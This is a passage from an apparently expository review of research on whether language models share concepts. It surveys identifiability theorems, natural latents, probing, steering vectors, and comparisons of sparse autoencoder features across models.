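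The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers either. The two networks can have different architectures, and Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem. A machine like Blockhead would satisfy the theorem if it looked up model C's final embedding for each context instead of a stored reply. Piantadosi and Hill define a concept's role by relations among internal states, so much of that role could lie in the computation that leads up to the embedding. The embedding adds little information beyond the probabilities, since under the diversity condition we can calculate it from the log-odds and the stored vectors.

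### When outputs are close but not identical

Separately trained models practically never have identical outputs, so for real models it matters whether nearly identical outputs guarantee nearly the same embeddings, up to a linear map. The usual measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For one context it is

Σ P(y | x) × log(P(y | x) / P′(y | x)),

where P and P′ are the two models' probabilities and the sum runs over all tokens. Researchers average it over contexts. It is zero only if the models agree completely, and standard training reduces the same quantity with the real distribution of text in place of P.

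Nielsen and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two models can be as small as we like while their embeddings remain far from any linear relation. Their construction swaps some of the stored vectors. Suppose a model reads a description of an animal and has to name it, and the only possible tokens are "robin", "penguin", "bat" and "toad". Model E stores a vector of length ρ for each name, pointing east, north, west and south in that order. Each of its embeddings has length 1 and points in the same direction as the vector for the right name. Model F is the same except that it swaps the vectors for "penguin" and "bat", and also swaps the embeddings for penguins and bats.

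In both models, the correct name has a logit of ρ, the two names orthogonal to it have 0, and the opposite name has −ρ, so the models give the correct name the same probability and differ only in the probabilities they give the wrong ones. After a description of a robin, "penguin" is more probable than "bat" in model E, but less probable in model F. As ρ grows, the probabilities of all the wrong names shrink towards zero, and the KL divergence between the models falls from 0.13 when ρ is 3 to 0.00007 when ρ is 12. The embeddings do not depend on ρ, so the difference between the two models' embeddings stays the same.

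No linear map turns E's embeddings into F's. The robin and the bat are opposite each other in E, and a linear map would keep them opposite, but in F they are at right angles. This matters to anyone looking for the concept of a bird, because a straight line can separate the robin and the penguin from the bat and the toad in E but not in F, where the birds lie to the east and west and the other animals to the north and south.

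Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of models built in this way. They measured how similar the embeddings were with the *mean canonical correlation*, which is 1 when a linear map connects them exactly and close to 0 when they have no linear relation. As they increased the length of the stored vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the correlation never rose above 0.001.

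They found something similar in networks they had trained rather than designed. They trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In one network, the photographs of trucks lay between those of cars and ships, and in another, between those of cars and horses. The two networks performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55. Their output distributions also differed substantially, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The result therefore shows that equally good models can arrange their categories differently, but not that models with nearly identical outputs do so after ordinary training.

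### Measures that include improbable tokens

The KL divergence did not reflect the difference between models E and F because it gives hardly any weight to improbable tokens. Nielsen and colleagues therefore proposed a distance based on log probabilities. Roughly, it rescales each token's log probabilities by how much the token's log-odds vary between contexts, then measures how much the difference between the two models' rescaled values varies. It repeats this with tokens and contexts swapped and takes the largest value. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2mε, where m is the number of dimensions.

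The guarantee is informative only when ε is below 1/(2m), where m is the number of dimensions. This threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.0001 for 4,096, a more realistic number for a language model. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the guarantee to apply.

In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, used a simpler measure. They shift the logits in each context so that they average zero, then calculate

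logit distance = √(average over contexts of Σ (u(y) − u′(y))²),

where u(y) and u′(y) are the two models' logits for token y. For models E and F this is √2 × ρ, which grows from 4.2 to 17.0 over the range in which the KL divergence almost vanishes. The new guarantee is that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − (logit distance)² / (m × v),

where v is the variance of the first model's logits in the direction in which they vary least, among the m directions that it uses. For models E and F, v is ρ² and the right side is 1 − 2ρ² / 2ρ² = 0, so the theorem correctly gives no assurance of similarity, whatever the length of the vectors.

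A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no token's probability ever falls below some value τ:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 × (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

But with 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the coefficient of the KL divergence at least 23 million. So in practice, a small KL divergence guarantees almost nothing about the embeddings.

Nielsen and colleagues tested this with *distillation*, in which one model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. They trained some students to minimise the KL divergence and others to minimise differences between logits. On synthetic data, both groups classified 99.9% of the points correctly, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories of photograph, the correlation was 0.52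 for the KL students and about 0.77 for the logit students.

The third dataset consisted of artificial images of birds from 33 classes, each labelled with one of 33 attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The teachers had learned both the classes and the attributes. The KL students named the class of bird more accurately than the logit students did. But linear classifiers trained to recover the attributes from the KL students' embeddings did barely better than the 3% expected from guessing. For one kind of logit student, the classifiers' accuracy was within 17 percentage points of the teacher's.

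These experiments don't completely separate the two measures. On the synthetic data and the bird images, the logit students also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the KL students did. Learning the teacher's outputs better may be part of the reason their embeddings were more like the teacher's.

The results also leave a lot unknown about large language models, since the networks in both papers worked with images or synthetic points and had at most 50 dimensions. Text often allows several plausible continuations, so training on it constrains more of the log-odds than training on a task with one right answer. But Nielsen and colleagues point out that in many contexts only a few tokens are plausible. In a synthetic task in the 2025 paper, wider networks had more similar output distributions and more similar embeddings. This gives some reason to expect large models to resemble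 each other, but it doesn't show how close two particular language models are.

The theorems imply that concepts are better compared by log-odds than by the most probable answer, and that improbable answers are worth measuring. When ρ is 12, a researcher who could only sample answers from model E would have to ask about a robin roughly 160,000 times, on average, to see "penguin" once.

### What all models with the same outputs share

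The linear identifiability theorem requires two models to have the same number of dimensions, and at least one of them to use every dimension. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops both requirements. Suppose model C's embeddings had a third number and every token stored a 0 in third place. The third number would never affect a logit, so it could record whether the text was in French, or be random, without changing the outputs. Marconato and colleagues proved that two models have the same output distribution exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their embeddings that affect the logits, and a matching map connects the corresponding parts of their stored vectors. These parts must have the same number of dimensions in both models, but the models' total numbers of dimensions can differ.

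They then asked which properties of one model must hold in every other model with the same outputs. One such property concerns a text followed by a question, such as "A penguin waddled past" and "Is the animal a bird?" The model computes one embedding at the end of the text and another at the end of the question. The property holds if, in the part of the embedding relevant to the answer,

f(text + question) = A f(text) + a,

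with the same matrix A and vector a for every text. A linear probe on the first embedding can then predict how the model would divide its probability between "yes" and "no", before the question has even appeared.

Marconato and colleagues proved that this property holds either in all models with a given output distribution or in none of them, provided that it concerns only the parts of the embeddings that affect the logits. If such a probe succeeds on one network, it can therefore succeed on any other network with the same output distribution. But the probe recovers the answer that the model would give, even if that answer is wrong, so a perfect probe will reproduce any mistakes in model B's answers about bats.

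Another property concerns parallel vectors. In many models, the difference between the stored vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part of the space that affects the logits, the two differences are parallel exactly when

log(P(easy) / P(easiest)) = β × log(P(lucky) / P(luckiest))

in every context, for some fixed number β other than zero. A researcher could check this from measured probabilities without looking inside the model at all.

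Outside that part of the space, models with the same outputs don't have to share any parallels. Yet published plots of trained models show parallels in the full vectors. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may happen to use all their dimensions, or that the training method or architecture favours some of the possible models over others. In either case, the outputs alone would not explain the parallels in the plots.

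If two models learned the distribution of text perfectly, their outputs would be identical and these theorems would apply to them. Marconato and colleagues explain that this may not happen, because the number of dimensions limits which distributions a model can represent, and because the formula for the probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, although some sequences never occur in real text. The proofs also require both models to have the same vocabulary, and models from different developers often have different ones. Marconato and colleagues expect a version of the result to hold for the tokens that two vocabularies share, but have not proved it.

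### Hidden variables behind the text

All the theorems so far relate models to each other, and they would hold just as well if the tokens were meaningless strings. To connect embeddings with concepts, a theorem needs an assumption about where text comes from. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden variables c, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context x and the next token y:

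P(x, y) = Σ P(x | c) × P(y | c) × P(c),

where the sum runs over all combinations of values of the hidden variables. Each variable has a limited number of possible values, and the variables can influence one another in any way.

From this and some further conditions, Liu and colleagues prove that a model which has learned the next-token probabilities perfectly has embeddings of the form

f(x) ≈ A log P(c | x) + b.

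Here log P(c | x) is a list of the log probabilities of each combination of hidden values, given the context. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every context. If one hidden variable were whether a text is about a bird, replacing a robin with a bat and changing nothing else would move the embedding in much the same direction in every text. This would explain why linear probes so often work.

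In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a version in which each hidden variable, or concept, has its own list of log probabilities given the context, and the embedding is a weighted sum of these log probabilities.

The assumptions are stronger than they look. In the formula for P(x, y), the context affects the next token only through the hidden variables. Suppose a text gives the code for a door and later starts to repeat it. The next digit depends on the code, so the hidden variables must include the code's digits. They must also include anything else in the context that could affect the next token, and much of that is not a concept in any ordinary sense.

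The 2026 result also requires the context to determine the value of nearly every hidden variable. "She walked to the bank" does not determine whether the text is about money or a river. The 2025 result has a slightly weaker requirement, because the context and the next token can determine the value together.

The proof in both papers also requires one more token than the embedding has dimensions, and the probabilities of the hidden variables must be nearly the same whichever of these tokens comes next. "Feathers" is much better evidence that a text is about a bird than "wheels" is, so the proof could not use both. Liu and colleagues defend this condition by arguing that a token usually depends on only a few concepts, while each concept can lead to many tokens. But a large change in the probability of a single concept is enough to violate the condition, and a model with 4,096 dimensions would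 need 4,097 tokens that give almost the same evidence about every concept.

Nobody knows the hidden variables behind real text, so Liu and colleagues could test their 2025 theorem on language models only indirectly. For each of 27 two-valued concepts, they took word pairs that differ in that concept alone, found the direction in which changing the concept moved the embeddings of Llama 2 and Pythia models, and trained a linear classifier. As the theorem predicts, each classifier aligned much more closely with its own concept's direction than with the other 26. But the directions and the classifiers came from the same word pairs, so they would probably have aligned whenever the embeddings encode these concepts linearly, whether or not hidden variables generate text as the theory assumes.

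Even if all the assumptions hold, we cannot tell from the outputs which concepts the hidden variables are. Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that many different sets of concept probabilities could produce the same embeddings, particularly if there are more concepts than dimensions. They prefer sets in which only a few concepts are active in any one context. This may be a sensible guess about how texts work, but it is another assumption that the output distribution cannot confirm.

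### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, do not assume that a system computes its predictions in any particular way. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice wants a guarantee that whatever hidden variable Bob uses, its value will determine the value of hers. She could then translate her concept into his terms. The guarantee depends on two conditions:

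- *Mediation*: if we fix the value of the hidden variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the variable accounts for everything that connects them.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out the value of the hidden variable, and so is X₂ alone.

A *natural latent* is a hidden variable that satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's variables satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

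Redundancy is enough for Bob's variable to determine Alice's. Once we fix the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of Alice's variable computed from X₁ is independent of the value computed from X₂. Redundancy means that these two values are always equal, and independent values can always be equal only if neither of them varies. Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because nothing in X₁ is left to vary once we fix it, and Alice's variable must then depend only on X₁. He could equally use X₂, so her variable must depend only on X₂ as well.

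The conditions need to hold only approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every possible bias equally likely. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent for any given bias. The majority result nearly satisfies redundancy, because someone who saw only the second batch could almost always tell which side came up more often in the first. Their average remaining uncertainty would be 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. According to the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most twice that uncertainty about the majority result, or about 0.12 bits.

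The majority result is not a natural latent. If Carol knows only that heads won, the coin might land heads 60% or 90% of the time, so she can still learn something about the second batch from the first. For rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the bias is approximately a natural latent when we divide 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500. Each batch gives a good estimate of the bias, and the batches are independent once the bias is known. If the die were fair, the estimated chance of a six from each batch would typically be within about 0.02 of the true value.

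Something similar could hold for the subject of an article. If a reader can tell from either half of an article that it is about penguins, the subject satisfies redundancy. Any hidden variable that explains everything connecting the two halves must therefore determine the subject. The subject probably doesn't satisfy mediation, because the halves also share an author, a style and a language. A natural latent would have to include these too, and the two halves may not have one.

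Bob can meet all the conditions of the guarantee without having a separate concept of a penguin or using the subject to predict anything. He can use the whole first half of the article as his hidden variable, which determines the subject only in the sense that the text contains the information. Wentworth and Lorell expect real systems to tend to use a natural latent instead, because their capacity is limited and a natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection, but they offer this as an intuition and have not proved it.

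Wentworth and Lorell also leave the agents the practical problem of working out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world. If Alice's word "bird" stands for a natural latent, Bob's hidden variable contains what he needs to translate it, but the theorem doesn't help him find it. The theorem also assumes that he and Alice make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. It allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but Wentworth and Lorell don't analyse what happens when the predictions differ slightly, as those of two trained models do.

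To apply the theorem to a language model, a researcher also has to decide which part of the model is the hidden variable. The final embedding mediates between the context and the next token, because the model calculates the token's probabilities from that embedding and a set of fixed vectors. But a redundant variable would then have to be readable from a single token, and a token such as "the" reveals almost nothing about the subject. If X₁ and X₂ are instead two long passages, all the activations from the first passage together mediate between them. Unsurprisingly, those activations determine the passage's subject, because they include the vectors for its words.

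## Comparing behaviour with representations measured inside models

If two models have identical outputs, a linear map connects their final embeddings, but the identifiability theorems don't cover earlier layers. When a developer releases a model's parameters, researchers can record its activations at every layer. They can check whether models with similar behaviour also have similar internal representations, and whether each concept corresponds to a single internal state.

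### Naming things from descriptions

The word "bat" can express two concepts, so a vector for the word may not be a vector for either concept. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* avoids this problem with a *reverse dictionary* task. Base models received a few descriptions with the matching words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had to supply the word. The researchers took the model's internal vector at the end of the new description as its representation of the concept.

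On objects from the THINGS database, LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the expected word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. To test whether the model was merely copying, the researchers included the description it had to name among the examples, but with a wrong label such as a random string. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correctly labelled examples of other concepts, it increasingly gave the correct word instead.

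The similarity structure also became more stable as the number of examples grew. The model's table of similarities after one example correlated at 0.80 with its table after 120 examples, and by 24 examples the correlation was 0.97. Across 67 models, those that named more than 70% of the objects had similar tables, while those that named fewer than half had tables that differed from one another. Models whose tables were closer to LLaMA3-70B's did better on the naming task (a rank correlation of 0.87) and on a range of other language tasks (0.83).

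So models that were good at this task represented the objects similarly. Part of this agreement is unsurprising, because the vectors came from the second-to-last layer, close to the output. But the theorems do not guarantee this agreement, since models C and D had the same outputs but different distances. The correlation with accuracy is harder to interpret, because larger models with more training data tend to do better in general, and scale could also make their tables more alike.

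The researchers then compared LLaMA3-70B's vectors with human judgements, with FastText as a baseline.

| Test | LLaMA3-70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with rated similarity of word pairs | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Odd-one-out choices predicted | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Objects assigned to the human category | 90.6% | 77.9% |

Guessing would predict a third of the odd-one-out choices correctly, and the agreement between people set a ceiling of 67.7%. People had made these choices from pictures, and the model's vectors predicted choices least well when they depended on colour or texture. The vectors also predicted people's ratings of objects on features such as the speed of various animals. Across 52 combinations of a category and a feature, the median correlation with the human ratings was 0.82, compared with a reliability of 0.95 for those ratings.

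To compare the model with brains, the researchers used scans of three people looking at pictures of the objects. They fitted a linear formula to predict activity at each point in the brain from LLaMA3-70B's vector for the object. It worked across much of the visual system, particularly in regions that respond to categories such as faces, bodies and places. A map built from human similarity judgements explained more of the activity in early visual areas. Good predictions show that the vectors contain information about distinctions the brain also makes, but not that the brain organises the objects in the same way, because the formula can give each number in a vector whatever weight fits best.

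### Intervening on the vectors

The same researchers warned that a model might not use these vectors when it produces ordinary text. In a follow-up, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the vectors changes the answer. They found that from the middle layers of Llama 3.1 70B onwards, the vectors for different objects vary along much the same directions in each layer. They call the space these directions span the *conceptual subspace*. Any activation vector is the sum of a part inside this subspace and a part outside it, so they could change one part without changing the other.

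| Intervention | Effect on the log probability of the correct word |
|---|---|
| Spoil the descriptions in the examples, then restore only the part inside | Recovers up to 91% of the loss |
| Spoil the words in the examples, then restore only the part inside | Recovers up to 88% of the loss |
| Spoil the description to be named, then restore only the part inside | Recovers up to 98% of the loss |
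| Remove the part inside | Falls by more than 1 at the most sensitive layers |
| Keep only the part inside | Stays nearly the same, except in the last layers |

A fall of 1 in the natural logarithm of a probability would reduce it from 0.90 to 0.33. This damage is substantial, but the model can often still produce the word, which suggests that it has another, partly effective way to reach the answer. Removing the part inside the model also did less damage when the prompt contained more examples.

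In the experiment most relevant to concepts, Xu and colleagues moved the difference between two concepts' vectors from one context to another. For the moon and the sun, for example, they would subtract the model's vector for the sun from its vector for the moon after one set of examples, rotate the result to fit the subspace after another set, and add it there to the vector for the sun. The model's preference shifted towards "moon" almost as strongly as when the difference came from the same set of examples. A relation between two concepts therefore had much the same effect on the answer in both contexts, which is close to what a conceptual role theorist would look for.

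Xu and colleagues compared each effect with that of a random subspace of the same size, which did far less. This is a fairly weak control because they had chosen the conceptual subspace for the large variation in activations along its directions. A random subspace contains little of that variation, so removing it would do little harm in any case. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of variation unrelated to the objects. The conceptual subspace also carries information about all the objects at once, so these experiments do not isolate a state that stands for the moon alone.

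### Broad categories and fine detail

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) judged the vectors to be less human-like. They digitised data from three classic psychology experiments in which people had judged 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. They then took vectors for the same items from the input layer and later layers of more than 40 models.

The k-means algorithm sorted each model's vectors into groups of nearby items, without using the human categories. The groups' agreement with the human categories was about 0.45 for the input vectors and 0.55 for the best layer, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times larger.

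The vectors did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to that of its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated the categories best were worse at typicality than the input layer. Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure.

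The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a model could judge typicality without comparing the vector for "robin" with the vector for "bird". Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities for texts did reflect how typical items were of Italian categories, and the vectors in the reverse-dictionary experiments predicted graded ratings well. The low correlations show that the distance between such vectors predicts typicality poorly, but the model may still have the information in another form.

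Shani and colleagues also asked how people and models balance compression against detail. Suppose someone sorts N items into groups, with n_c items in group c. Their score for the grouping is

L = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c + β × distortion.

The terms before the distortion term measure, in bits, how much an item's group reveals about which item it is. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group, and it is weighted by β, which is set to 1. A low score means that the groups are few and tight.

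Suppose a model's vectors put the robin at 0 on a line, the bat at 1, the penguin at 4 and the toad at 5. Any division into two pairs adds 2 − 1 = 1 bit to the score. Pairing the robin with the bat and the penguin with the toad gives the lowest distortion, 0.25, and a score of 1.25. A person might instead pair the robin with the penguin, because both are birds, and the bat with the toad. Every animal is then 2 from the centre of its group, so the distortion is 4 and the score is 5.

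In the real data, the groups that k-means found in the models' vectors scored lower than the human categories, however many groups it made. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people accept a less efficient system that preserves more meaning. But the formula needs a vector for every item, and the human experiments produced only categories and ratings, so the distortion of the human categories was apparently calculated from a model's vectors. K-means looks for the groups with the least distortion in those same vectors, so, as in the example, it would almost always beat categories that people had formed in some other way. The result confirms that human categories are not the tightest groups in a model's vectors, but it is poor evidence that people and models have different aims. The score also did not correlate significantly with the models' results on a standard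 test of knowledge.

### One concept in several formats

A researcher can test whether a single internal state underlies a concept by asking about the concept in different ways and comparing the states involved. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) did this for seven relations, including "is the opposite of" and "is the plural of". They gave four models examples of each relation as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English.

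They studied *attention heads*, the components of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. To find the heads responsible for performing the task, they scrambled the examples in a prompt so they no longer showed the relation. They then replaced the output of one head with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The *function vector* is the sum of the outputs of the heads that raised this probability most. Earlier researchers had often treated it as the model's representation of the relation.

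In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Within one type of question, the vectors for all the relations pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

The model could still share part of its state for "opposite" between the two formats despite this result. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a part for the format, with length 3, and a part for the relation, with length 1, and that all the different parts are orthogonal. Two relations in the same format then have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The same relation in two formats has a similarity of only 0.1, even though the part for the relation is identical. To distinguish this case from a real difference between the relation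 parts, a researcher could subtract the average vector for each format and compare what remains.

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent a relation in the same way whatever the format. For each head, they measured how similar its outputs were for each pair of prompts, and checked how well these similarities separated pairs with the same relation from pairs with different ones. The *concept vector* is the sum of the best heads' outputs. The top 20 heads of each kind had between zero and four in common, depending on the model.

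The concept vectors are stable partly because the researchers chose these heads for being stable across formats. For a more independent test, they added the vectors to a model's activations while it processed a new prompt. The prompt mixed examples of opposites and English words translated into French, and ended with "salty". Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation, and "sweet" had a probability of 2%. The table gives the largest increases in probability, in percentage points, after the researchers added a vector for "opposite".

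| Where the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" and "dou", +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin the French words *sucré* and *doux*, so the function vector from French questions still encoded the relation, along with a tendency to answer in French. The function vector from multiple-choice questions mostly made the model more likely to produce an opening bracket, as if to choose option (a) or (b). Across all relations and models, concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, but their effects varied less between formats.

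However, concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, and restoring the concept heads' outputs in a scrambled prompt did not recover performance on the task. The vectors seem able to strengthen a relation already in the prompt but not to introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the relation and the function heads apply it, or that the concept heads may be a backup the model rarely needs.

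This makes it hard to pick out the state that carries the concept of an opposite. Millière and Buckner require a representation both to carry information and to guide the system's behaviour. Function vectors clearly guide the answer, but they also encode the format. Concept vectors are more abstract but guide the answer only in some circumstances. Such a split could help explain why a model answers inconsistently across tasks, though nobody has yet traced such an inconsistency to these heads.

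### Networks with the same output

Good performance does not always lead to one way of organising knowledge, despite the convergence among accurate language models. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample using much simpler networks that generate images. Each network draws only one picture. It takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so the finished picture shows its behaviour on every possible input. A researcher can also draw what each internal unit computes as a separate picture.

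One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same layers and connections but random starting weights. They then trained it by standard methods to copy the skull, and the two pictures look the same.

The networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, the left and right sides of the skull are symmetric from the early layers on, and different units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained copy, the symmetry appears only in the last layer, and the earlier layers contain a patchwork of patterns that look nothing like a skull. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas changing one in the copy distorts the picture without any clear meaning.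 Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation *fractured*, because it represents one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because it mixes things that ought to vary separately.

They present the extension to language models as a hypothesis and call the skull an imperfect analogy. Their behavioural evidence includes an old failure of GPT-3. In all three trials of each question, it correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but gave the wrong total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They infer that GPT-3 had separate mechanisms for adding different kinds of object, but a single unreliable mechanism could also fail on one of two questions. A language model's inputs also vary far more than the pixels of one picture, so reusing a mechanism would be more useful. People's choices shaped the Picbreeder network over many generations, so we don't know how common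 such tidy networks are.

Even so, the skull example shows that two networks can produce identical output while being organised very differently inside. Davidson and Dennett would have no reason to say that only one of the networks grasps symmetry, but someone who individuates concepts by relations among internal states would. The internal difference does affect behaviour once somebody changes the networks. To look for a similar effect in language models, a researcher could train two similar models on the same new fact about birds and see whether their other answers about birds change in the same way.

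### Searching for a concept by its shape

To find the state that carries a concept, researchers usually train a probe on examples that people have labelled. This trains the probe to detect the human concept, which it may do even if the model relies on a different one. In a LessWrong post, Hänni describes searching for a concept by its "shape" instead. The researcher writes down the relations that the concept must satisfy, then looks for a feature of the model's activations that satisfies them, without using any labels. This resembles Ramsification, a philosophical method that defines a theory's new terms as whatever makes the theory true.

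The best-known example is a method for finding what a model takes to be true, from Burns and colleagues (2022). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. The researcher completes each question with "yes" and then with "no", and records the model's activations for both versions. She subtracts the average of all the "yes" activations from each of them and does the same for "no", so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word. She then trains a probe that gives the two versions the values p₊ and p₋, between 0 and 1, and minimises the average of

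(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two values sum to 1. The second is included because a probe that always gave 0.5 would also make the first term zero, without distinguishing anything.

| Probe | p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts "yes", rejects "no" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
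| Accepts both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

This loss includes no information about which answers are correct, but the feature that the method found in language models correlated fairly well with the truth. Hänni took this as a promising sign for other concepts.

Many features other than the correct answer also give a probe zero loss. Suppose a probe accepts "yes" if the animal in the question can fly, whether or not it is a bird. For the penguin it gives 0 to "yes" and 1 to "no", and for the bat it gives 1 and 0. Its loss is zero, the same as for a probe that gets every answer right. A probe that always accepts the false answer also has zero loss, as does one that accepts whichever answer a coin toss assigned to each question. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that every way of dividing questions into two groups has a corresponding probe with the lowest possible loss. In one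 of their experiments, they added one of two irrelevant words to each question, and the method often found a probe that distinguished the added words instead of the answers.

The search is narrower in practice than in the proof, because the probe has to draw a flat boundary through the model's activations, and a model is unlikely to contain a list of coin tosses. But a model may well represent whether an animal flies, or which answer the user seems to want, and these rivals matter most. Hänni admits a similar problem with searching for a model's preferences, since the relations that utilities must satisfy also hold for the expected value of any other quantity.

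Requiring more relations would rule out more rivals. A researcher could require that the "bird" feature be present whenever the "penguin" feature is, and that the "feathers" feature be present whenever the "bird" feature is. She would then have to find the features for penguins and feathers at the same time, which brings back the problem of holism. The relations she writes down also come from her own concept of a bird. If model B treats flying as nearly sufficient for being a bird, searching for a feature that fits those relations may miss the concept B uses.

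### Matching features across models

A search by shape would be easier with a list of the features that a model actually uses. A *sparse autoencoder* is an attempt to produce one. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few items at a time out of a large dictionary. One common version computes

x̂ = D TopK(Ex + e) + d,

where x is the activation vector and x̂ is the reconstruction. The matrix E, with the constants e, gives every item in the dictionary a score. TopK keeps the highest k scores and sets the others to zero, and D, with the constants d, turns the remaining scores back into a vector. Researchers hope that each item will respond to one recognisable thing, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency, which single units in the model often do not.

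If two models share concepts, we might expect their dictionaries to contain matching features. But we first need to know how well two dictionaries of the same model match. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only their random starting weights.

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they used the *Hungarian algorithm*, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They paired the features once using the vectors in E and once using those in D. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

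Two dictionaries of about 32,000 items from Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while dictionaries of 131,000 items from Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in each had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words.

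How many features autoencoders share depends on the method. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found an overlap of over 90%, but those studies used smaller dictionaries and a different rule for keeping scores low. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that kind of rule and with longer training, but less with larger dictionaries. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

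A low matching rate between two models is weak evidence that their concepts differ. If 30% of model A's features matched features in model B, that rate would be no lower than the rate between two dictionaries of the same model, Llama 3 8B. One dictionary might have a single feature for birds while another has separate features for songbirds, seabirds and poultry. One-to-one matching would then miss most of what the two dictionaries have in common.

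In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether features that match across models have similar relations to one another, rather than how many features match. They ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They then compared how the paired features' vectors were arranged in the two dictionaries, using measures that do not change if one space is rotated, one of which correlates the distances between features.

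The arrangements of features in the middle layers of different models were much more similar than when Lan and colleagues paired the features at random. Groups of features for particular subjects, such as emotions, also had similar arrangements in different models. Lan and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that features for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

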